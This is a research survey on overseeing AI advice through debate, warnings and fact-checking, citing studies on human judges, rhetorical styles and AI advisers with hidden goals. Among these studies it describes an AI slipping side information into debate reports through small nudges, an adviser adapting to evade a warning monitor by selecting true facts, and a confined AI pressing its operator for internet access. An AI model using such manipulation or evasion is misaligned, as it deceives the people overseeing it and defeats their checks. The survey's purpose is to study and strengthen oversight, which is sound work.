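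*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which an AI works through a long computation and reports, at each step, the probability that the next bit is a 1. Its opponent can stop it and challenge a report. The judge then estimates the probability from human judgments, and the AI loses if its report was off by at least 1/(4d), where d is at least 150 and is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors. When d is 150, an error of about 0.17 percentage points is enough for the AI to lose.

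Now suppose the AI knows a fact unrelated to the question, such as whether poor maintenance caused the damage. It raises every report by a small amount Δ if poor maintenance was the cause and lowers it by Δ if not. As long as Δ stays below 1/(16d), or about 0.04 percentage points, this barely changes the AI's chance of winning. But the information the transcript reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of what there was to learn.

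The theorem guarantees a leak, but in this model the leak is slow. At the largest safe nudge, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million rounds. But an AI that argues in ordinary language has much more freedom, because it chooses its examples, their order and its wording. The model also measures what the transcript reveals, not what the judge comes to believe. Some side information would be useful. If the maintenance really was poor, for example, the engineer might want to know.

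Holland and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They also let the opponent challenge the average of the last W reports. Random errors tend to average out but a steady nudge doesn't, so the judge can detect nudges as small as 1/(d√W). Catching the largest nudge that could previously escape detection takes a window of 256 rounds. An AI that nudges this much then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest AI with a true claim still wins at least 60%.

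The judge has to do more work, and catching a nudge half as large requires a window four times as long. The check also catches only a bias that is consistently in the same direction, so it would miss an agent that picks its one example from a colleague's week on duty. *Unexploitable search* addresses the wider problem of tasks with many correct solutions. It proposes a further competitive game in which, at equilibrium, the AI doesn't exploit its remaining freedom to choose among those solutions.

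### Allowing for the checker's mistakes

The proofs about debate treat human judgment as the standard of what is correct, so by definition a person can't be wrong about the last small question. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption. In its setup, there is one AI and no opponent, and a person tests the AI's claim with a series of small checks. The person rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

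For example, a conference organiser wants to know whether an AI's timetable has any clashes. She writes a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and repeatedly picks one at random to check against the records. Let p be the chance that a random check lands on a broken requirement if there is one, and c the chance that she carries out a check correctly. A faulty timetable then passes each check with probability at most 1 − cp. She can accept the timetable after n passes if (1 − cp)ⁿ is below the risk she is willing to take. This holds whatever the AI says, because it can't influence which requirement she picks.

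She can also reject a sound timetable by mistake, because a single misreading can be enough. If the AI always supplies the right records, she approves a sound timetable with probability at least cⁿ. The table shows what follows if she accepts a 5% risk of approving a faulty one.

| Chance that a check lands on the flaw | Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed | A sound timetable's guaranteed chance |
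|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 332 | almost 0% |

With 100 requirements and a single clash, random checking works so badly that going through the whole list twice would take fewer checks. Random checking suits claims for which one quick check has a good chance of exposing any error, which is true of some calculations but few business plans. The advantage of debate is that an opponent who could point to the clash would save the organiser most of the work.

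Systematic error still affects the value of c. The guarantee requires a value that holds against every AI, including one that gives accurate answers but makes them hard to check, so an average from ordinary users would be too optimistic.

Nobody has measured c for people, and Zhang and colleagues used AI models in both roles. Their trials did not use the acceptance rule from the proofs, so they only suggest how a weaker checker might perform. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of those answers. Haiku accepted 9% when Sonnet also knew it was facing a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was not told to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones.

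## Tests of debate with human judges

In most tests of debate, a person chooses between a right and a wrong answer after two debaters have each argued for one. Researchers often compare this with a single adviser who is assigned an answer at random, and so argues for the wrong one half the time.

Early results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two rounds did not help people answer hard questions about a written passage. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered questions about a science-fiction story they had not read, but the debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could show them short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, partly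 because it was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions, and their human judges were right up to 88% of the time, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

In the two later experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. So some of the benefit probably came from having someone find the right passage. That would still help the engineer at the payments company, who may open any record but has only an afternoon.

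### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used short detective stories with known culprits to test whether debaters can exploit judges' systematic errors. One AI accused the culprit and another an innocent suspect. Each told the story from its own side, made its accusation and then replied to the other. The judge never saw the original story, but both debaters had to keep to its facts.

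The researchers made 17 versions of the debate for each of four stories, 68 in all. One version of each debate was plain. In the other 16, an AI rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four styles. It rewrote the side accusing the culprit in half of these versions and the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half.

| Style | What the AI did | Shift toward the side using it (percentage points) |
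|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as offering only two explanations when there were more | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic-sounding terms | 7.2 |
| Length | Added a second supporting reason | 11.1 |

Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only about 75 people saw each style. No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the differences between styles could be due to chance.

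In the statistical model behind the 8.6-point estimate, 69.3% of judges agree with the first speaker when that speaker uses one of the styles, and 52.0% agree when the opponent uses it. Moving a style from one side to the other therefore changes about 17 verdicts in 100, which is twice the estimate.

It is less clear how much a style adds to a plain argument. In the plain debates, 71% of judges agreed with the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a style and 50% when the second speaker did, so the styles seem to have helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference between the speakers may be due to chance.

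The estimate also depends on how Liu and colleagues selected the debates. Before showing a rewritten debate to people, they gave it to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the style and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore describe rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and the average effect of unselected rhetoric is probably smaller. As a made-up example, if a third of the drafts would move people by 12 points and the rest would have no effect, the average effect would be 4 points. If 90% of the effective drafts and 40% of the others passed the test, the drafts that passed would average 6.4 points.

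This selection alone could not have created the effect, because the people who judged the debates did not help choose them. It may even be weaker than the selection that occurs when a debater is trained to win, since training also keeps what works and discards the rest, but over far more attempts. Liu and colleagues told their AIs which styles to use and did not test whether an AI would learn such styles on its own.

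The "length" style had the largest estimated effect, but it is also a doubtful example of manipulation. It added a relevant reason backed by facts from the story, so judges who found the longer case stronger may have been responding to evidence.

A more basic problem is that the judges were right only about 52% of the time, and did no better in the plain debates. The task was hard because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story suspected most. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate helped.

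Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first could instead have been easier.

Recognising the rhetoric may have protected some people. After giving their verdicts, 30% of those who had read a rewritten debate correctly identified which side had used a rhetorical style. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people may also be more willing to call a side biased once they have rejected it, and those who correctly identified the side using the style were no better at finding the culprit.

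Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. Most of this difference came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which the thief's heels had left marks in the carpet and an innocent colonel had large coat pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did somewhat worse than the rest, so looking for physical evidence doesn't help in every case.

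### Judges who begin with the wrong answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote debates on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. People chose one of two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who instead questioned a single adviser became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

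The size of the gain partly reflects the debate group's low starting accuracy. Its members did worse than chance at first, so tossing a coin the second time would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. They also started 10 points below the people with a single adviser and finished only 9 points above them.

Carro and colleagues also tried combining several people's judgments. When they weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy further. Confidence was a useful guide in this study, since people who were at least 75% confident after reading were right 74% of the time. But in the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so an overseer can't assume that her confidence means she is right.

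Results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The stronger models had probably learned many of the facts already and so had little to gain. Models would do most of the judging in training through debate, so good results with people don't settle whether it would work.

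Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on it and half with sceptical ones, to assess claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The judges could question the AI over three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with a single adviser.

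Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. A single adviser, however, lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63% to 56% and raised that of the sceptics from 59% to 64%. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of sessions with an adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. Having an opponent seems to have helped mainly by stopping people from abandoning correct beliefs.

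### Checking an answer one has already seen

An overseer usually knows what the AI recommends before she starts checking. This makes her prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency in two experiments, using questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on three questions in four.

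In the first experiment, 192 people guessed the answers to four questions, discussed each one with the AI, and answered again. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This group got 73% right in the end, compared with 69% for the rest, but did not improve significantly more. Reading both sides did help when the AI's own answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

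In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%.

People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people surer of its conclusion. Similarly, if the engineer checks five figures on page 9 of her agent's thirty pages and all five are correct, she may feel surer of the plan, even though the load test left out the busiest hour.

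### Both sides, one side or neither

The experiments that compared debate with a single adviser give these results:

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% → 74% | about 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50% → 80% | about 50% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
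| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

In three of the four rows, people did better after reading both sides than after reading one. But the single adviser in these experiments was wrong about half the time, and few companies would keep using an AI agent that was wrong that often.

In Rahman and colleagues' results, people ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. As a rough estimate, if an adviser is right in a share p of cases, a reader's accuracy should be about 37 + 47p percent. This equals the 70% accuracy from debate when p is about 0.7, so readers would be more accurate with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser is right more often than that.

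In the earlier example, four in five of the agent's plans were sound. At that rate, the engineer would be right about 75% of the time after reading only the agent's case, about 70% after a debate, and 80% if she approved every plan unread. People in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues would also have done slightly better if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

The estimate assumes that people respond to a usually reliable adviser as they did to an unreliable one, but they might well trust the reliable one more. It also counts every mistake equally, but reading both sides is more valuable if the agent's rare bad plans are the most damaging, because a debate is most useful when the agent is wrong. A single adviser may also become more dangerous as AI improves. Recchia and colleagues cite a finding by Khan and colleagues that people agreed more with stronger advisers and were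 less accurate as a result.

The evidence that reading both sides beats reading neither is weaker. In two recent experiments, people's accuracy after a debate was 7 and 16 points higher than that of their first guesses. But none of these debate experiments included a group that left the arguments unread and spent the time on their own research, as an overseer could.

The closest comparison is a group of ten people whom Recchia and colleagues asked to research the same 48 questions without AI. They got 73% right, about the same as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers were useless, but the result suggests that skilled researchers may lose little by ignoring the AI's answers.

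A short critique might also provide much of the benefit of a debate with less to read. Elasky and colleagues had one AI propose solutions to programming and logic problems and another say whether it agreed and why. This helped a weaker AI judge in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The study didn't test human judges, but the engineer could try the same thing by asking a second AI for one page of objections and spending her afternoon checking them against the company's records.

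## Advisers with hidden goals, and warnings to the reader

A warden is a second AI that sends the reader private warnings while the adviser is still arguing, whereas a critic writes a page of objections after the argument is complete. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a warden with 120 people, who each made four decisions with help from an AI adviser. The adviser had a hidden goal in two of the four decisions, picked at random. Only some participants had a warden.

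In the hiring case, participants read a job description and the profiles of two candidates, discussed them with an AI consultant for about ten turns, and chose one. The honest consultant aimed only to help them choose, while the dishonest one tried to get the weaker candidate hired. After each of the consultant's messages, the warden either stayed silent or wrote to the participant. In one note, it accused the consultant of "fear-mongering and escalating pressure" and pointed out that the consultant had not produced the evidence the participant kept asking for.

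Across all four decisions, dishonest advisers got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the adviser's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Decision | What the dishonest adviser wanted | Drop in its success with a warden (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 |
| Business strategy | A bold plan likely to pay less | 38 |
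| File access | All of the user's files, to build one website | 39 |
| Investment | A fund that paid the adviser a high fee | 45 |

The drop in the hiring case was not statistically significant, with only about 30 conversations on each side of the comparison. But there is a plausible reason the warden would do worse there. Participants choosing a fund could calculate which had the best average return, and the warden could tell them to stick to their calculations. No calculation can show which candidate is better, and an honest consultant also has to mention candidates' weaknesses. The engineer reviewing her agent's thirty-page plan is in a position more like the hiring committee's.

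The 65.4% also includes people who would have chosen badly anyway, since nobody in the study decided without an adviser.

### What false alarms cost

The warden made honest advisers less successful too, lowering the share of people who made the right decision with them by 8.6 percentage points. In one hiring conversation, an honest consultant raised doubts about a candidate called Jordan just after the participant had said they preferred him or her, and the warden flagged this as an attempt to overturn the decision. In the investment case, it flagged honest advice about average returns as possible manipulation, which encouraged some people to avoid risk.

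The other two decisions are less worrying. People who refused to give an honest assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed instead, which is arguably better practice. In the strategy case, the warden moved people toward the better plan even when the adviser was honest.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common dishonest advisers are. Suppose 100 advisers in every 1,000 have a hidden goal. At the rates in the study, a warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and cause about 77. If 300 in 1,000 had a hidden goal, it would prevent 105 and cause 60. The two numbers are equal when about one adviser in five is dishonest. If following a dishonest adviser did ten times as much harm as ignoring an honest one, the harm prevented would equal the harm caused at about one in forty. A payments company might well use a warden for changes it can't reverse,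 accepting the false alarms, and do without one for routine changes.

This calculation assumes that people keep paying attention. Four short conversations can't show whether an overseer who has seen dozens of false alarms would still read the next note.

### How often people notice steering

Without help, few people realise that an AI is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. After participants had chosen, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

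| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Placed them high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed them first in a chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

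The last column counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero, and most people noticed none. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot argued for sponsored books without labels, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Choosing a free book is a weak test of vigilance, though, because most participants valued their choice so little that they swapped it for a dollar.

The labels lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which could be chance, whereas the warden more than halved the success of dishonest advisers. One likely reason is that a label discloses only the adviser's interest, while the warden answers particular arguments and suggests what to do about them. In simulations with AI models as decision-makers, Wachowiak and colleagues found that dishonest advisers succeeded 23 points more often when the warden could send only a fixed notice of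 risk, with no explanation. They haven't repeated that comparison with people.

A warning can also help people who never notice the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points, for instance by flattering them or praising a worse, more expensive hotel. For some participants, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a second model detected manipulation, and a short message prompted them to think again. People with no warnings followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, versus 53.7% for people who saw warnings they could dismiss. Half of the first group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the second.

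Yet 80% of all participants never used the button for flagging a manipulative message, and those who saw the warnings flagged no more than the rest. So a company can't judge whether warnings work by counting how many problems its overseers report.

Participants who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not reliably different from having no warnings. This result is tentative, with 30 people in each group, but it is a reason not to assume that more demanding warnings protect people better. When participants were taught about the tactics beforehand, the rate fell to about 60%, which could also be chance.

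*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect on beliefs. Its 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing a harmful goal, such as risky investments for someone who asked about managing money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without warnings and 3.3 points with them. The warnings, which began after the chatbot's third reply, tagged manipulative replies and let readers click to see the phrase, the tactic and the motive behind it.

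The chatbot planned each reply before writing it, and the interface took the labels for those warnings from that plan, which included the chosen tactic and motive. A real warden would not have this information. Every participant talked to the manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much such warnings would damage trust in an honest one.

### When questions bring more persuasion

Overseers who question an adviser they doubt can make matters worse, according to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Walsh describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they queried its recommendation, GPT-4 added statistics to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater care, but kept its conclusion. After still more questions,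 it combined appeals to its own credibility, more argument and friendlier language.

Nobody had given GPT-4 a hidden goal. The researchers connect its behaviour to training that makes a model engaging. An honest adviser that was right would also offer more figures, so the pattern alone doesn't prove manipulation. Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the episode suggests that questioning an adviser is a poor way to test its advice. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI criticise the output. For the engineer, that means looking up the nightly double charges in the payment records before asking the agent to defend page 22.

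### What developers test

AI companies run their own tests of manipulation, mostly to find out what a model could do to the public. Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model reaches such a level when it could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, sets out two measures. Propensity is how often the AI uses manipulative cues. Efficacy is how far people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking with the AI, compared with people who only read information cards. The paper reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Google DeepMind bases tests of its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these methods (Google DeepMind,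 2026).

A developer needs both measures because one may not predict the other. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected conversations between 1,035 people and AI advisers, some of which had hidden motives. Scores from four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. AI models asked to predict the change in belief directly did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. A model that scores well because it rarely flatters or threatens could therefore still be very good at changing minds.

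Google's policy also leaves a gap in oversight. The April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that somebody uses the model to manipulate people on a large scale. If a model reached the framework's level for manipulation, Google would have to make the risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally. The engineers who review the model's work inside Google would be among the first people it could persuade. The framework treats misaligned models separately, through levels for stealth, awareness of their own situation and ability to do AI research. The April version also introduced lower warning levels for several risks, but not for manipulation, and in March Google DeepMind still described its manipulation level as exploratory.

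OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and chose to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for persuasion that year either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The code's definition is closer to the engineer's problem than Google's, because it includes the targeting of people who make high-stakes decisions as well as large populations.

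### Can a weaker model recognise manipulation?

In an online exchange with Wei Dai, Paul Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose the engineer's agent drafts 50 messages, predicts how she would react to each, and sends the one most likely to mislead her. A defender with the same abilities could make the same prediction about the message that arrives, then warn her or hold it back. This is reassuring only if the defender is as capable as the agent, and people overseeing the most capable AI available usually have only weaker defenders.

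The warden results look better. Besides their experiment with people, Wachowiak and colleagues ran thousands of conversations in which an AI model played the person being persuaded. The 14 situations included a confined AI asking its safety operator for internet access and a researcher pressing a reviewer to release a model with unresolved safety problems. Dishonest advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Honest advisers' success also fell by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than in the experiment with people.

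A more capable warden helped surprisingly little. Advisers succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the model it protected, and 10.8% of the time against one as capable as the adviser. These figures probably overstate how effective wardens are in general, because the AI models followed the warden's advice more closely than people did.

Part of the explanation may be that a warden only needs to recognise familiar tricks. Its instructions were to look for false urgency, impersonated authority, guilt and growing pressure, and a model can spot these without being able to devise a better argument. Several wardens did better than an instruction telling the AI decision-makers to be suspicious, but that instruction also worked fairly well, which suggests that some of the wardens' benefit came just from prompting suspicion.

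Other attempts show that detection depends heavily on how subtle the manipulation is. The detector in the Paris experiment missed only about one in eight of the planned manipulations, but many of the planned manipulations were conspicuous, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. It also flagged more than a fifth of the ordinary messages, although human coders found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of those. Smith and colleagues deliberately made their chatbot subtler. When two of them labelled 100 of its replies, their agreement was moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier that saw only the text had an agreement of between 0.01 and 0.11 with their labels. The team therefore abandoned the classifier and had their interface rely on the chatbot's own plans.

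Dai worried about a manipulative adviser that sounds exactly like an honest person. It could write several natural messages each time and always send the one that best suits its purpose. Christiano replied that a defender would eventually notice the messages leaning the same way too often. As a made-up example, suppose an honest message about a plan has a 50% chance of favouring it. An adviser that drafts two such messages each time, and sends a favourable one if it has one, will favour the plan 75% of the time. A defender that flags any adviser with at least eight favourable messages out of ten would catch about 53% of these manipulators and wrongly accuse about 5% of honest advisers.

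But if the plan is good, an honest adviser might also favour it 75% of the time. The warden could then tell the two apart only by knowing how good the plan is. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty, and thought it would arise only where the right conclusion depends on things that others know but the reader and her AI don't. The engineer and her warden are in that situation, because her agent has spent months with the payment data.

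### An adviser that adapts to the warden

In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiments, the dishonest adviser's instructions did not mention a warden, and it never saw the warden's notes, so it had little reason to avoid the tactics the warden was looking for. An adviser trained against the warden would learn which wording triggers a warning. It could stop using guilt and urgency and rely on choosing which true facts to mention. The warden's instructions would then help the adviser, because they tell the warden to stay silent when its concerns are speculative.

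However, adapting can make an adviser less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to hide their intent, the share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. If hiding from a warden weakens an adviser as much, the warden would give some protection even when it never sends a note. But these chatbots were only following an instruction, and training might find methods that are both persuasive and hard to notice. Even when hiding their intent, the chatbots led 14 percentage points more people to choose sponsored books than simply putting those books first did.

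A proposal from October 2022, *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), would have defenders do the adapting first:

1. In a secure setting, developers train a "persuader" to convince people of true and false statements whose answers are known.
2. A second AI studies the conversations and describes the tactics that worked.
3. A limited "detector" learns to recognise those tactics.
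4. The persuader trains again, now against people who have the detector's help, until it stops finding new tactics.

The developer would then release the detector and keep the persuader locked away. To get past the detector, a released model would have to invent, during ordinary use, a trick that the persuader had missed while training to find tricks. Repeating this process with human participants for each new generation of models would take time. Developers would also be deliberately building a highly manipulative AI, and its methods could leak before the defences were ready.

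The author doubts that the method would work for superintelligent AI, and accepts that it can't detect some kinds of manipulation, such as tactically leaving out good things about a group. The load test on page 9 of the agent's plan also misleads by leaving something out, in this case the busiest hour. A warden that reads only the conversation would find no suspicious sentence to flag. To catch the omission, it would need access to the payment records and a reason to check that hour.

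## Removing false statements

A warden leaves the agent's text unchanged. A stricter policy would have a program check every factual claim in the thirty pages and delete the false ones before the engineer reads them. If the agent claimed to have run a test that it never ran, she wouldn't see that claim. The program would only need to recognise factual errors, which other people can verify, rather than manipulation in general. But it wouldn't delete the description of the load test on page 9, because every statement about that test is true.

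### Arguing with and without lies

Costello and colleagues measured how much less persuasive an AI is when it has to keep to the facts. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants rated their belief again. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

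| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Even so, when the AI was free to lie, arguing against them had no significant advantage on average over arguing for them, though it did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

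Instructing the AI to be accurate removed about two-thirds of its power to promote the theories but hardly any of its power to argue against them. An overseer would hope for this pattern, since an honest adviser would lose little under such a rule. But this comparison between experiments is less reliable than comparing the two directions within each experiment. Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for each experiment, those in the third were about eleven years younger on average, and the researchers treat that experiment's results as exploratory.

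The remaining 4.6 points also understate how much an AI can persuade people with true statements. In 14.8% of the conversations, the AI told to promote a theory accurately did not argue for it, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, belief rose by nearly 8 points, or 64% of the standard model's effect. Deleting false sentences from a finished document would not make the AI change sides, so 8 points is probably the better estimate of the persuasive effect that would remain after filtering.

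The few remaining false claims don't seem to explain the effect, because belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of individual claims from the truth of the conclusion they support, and a fact-checker tests only the claims.

Correcting false claims afterwards worked well. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for their theory read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, and then talked with a second AI that rebutted its false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the second AI had the whole conversation and the first one's instructions, and the people knew that someone had set out to mislead them. The engineer would have neither advantage. A rebuttal also has fewer claims to correct when most of them are true.

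The fourth experiment used newer models, which were again free to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false. The models differ in other ways, but the share of false claims was clearly a poor guide to how much people's beliefs changed. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. This behavior protects the public from people who misuse the model, but it would help the engineer less if the agent itself aimed to mislead her.

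### Claims the checker cannot settle

The fact-checker in these experiments could search the web, where people have written a great deal about conspiracy theories. But the engineer's agent writes mostly about data that only her company holds, so a program without access to the payment records could neither confirm nor refute the double charges on page 22. She would lose the most useful page in the document if the program deleted everything it couldn't confirm, but an invented test could also get through if it kept such claims.

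Evidence of this kind easily misleads AI models. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models false claims with fabricated evidence that was hard to disprove. The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and the evidence raised their ratings by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.9 without the evidence to 3.9 with it.

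Wan and colleagues then had another model describe what each piece of evidence seemed designed to make the reader believe, and put that description before the evidence. Belief fell by 8% to 41%, depending on the models involved. All the evidence in that test was fabricated, so the result doesn't show how often such a warning would discredit an honest report.

### Misleading with true statements

*Paltering* is using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from keeping quiet while someone makes a mistake. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of President Bill Clinton, who said of Monica Lewinsky in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the statement true.

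In their main experiment, 80 students each negotiated face to face to sell a piece of land to a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned to develop it commercially. The researchers prompted the sellers to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. The rest stressed their experience with housing, saying, for example, that they had only ever developed residential property.

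| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the land was for commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the real plan. Their trust in the palterers then fell nearly as far as their trust in the liars.

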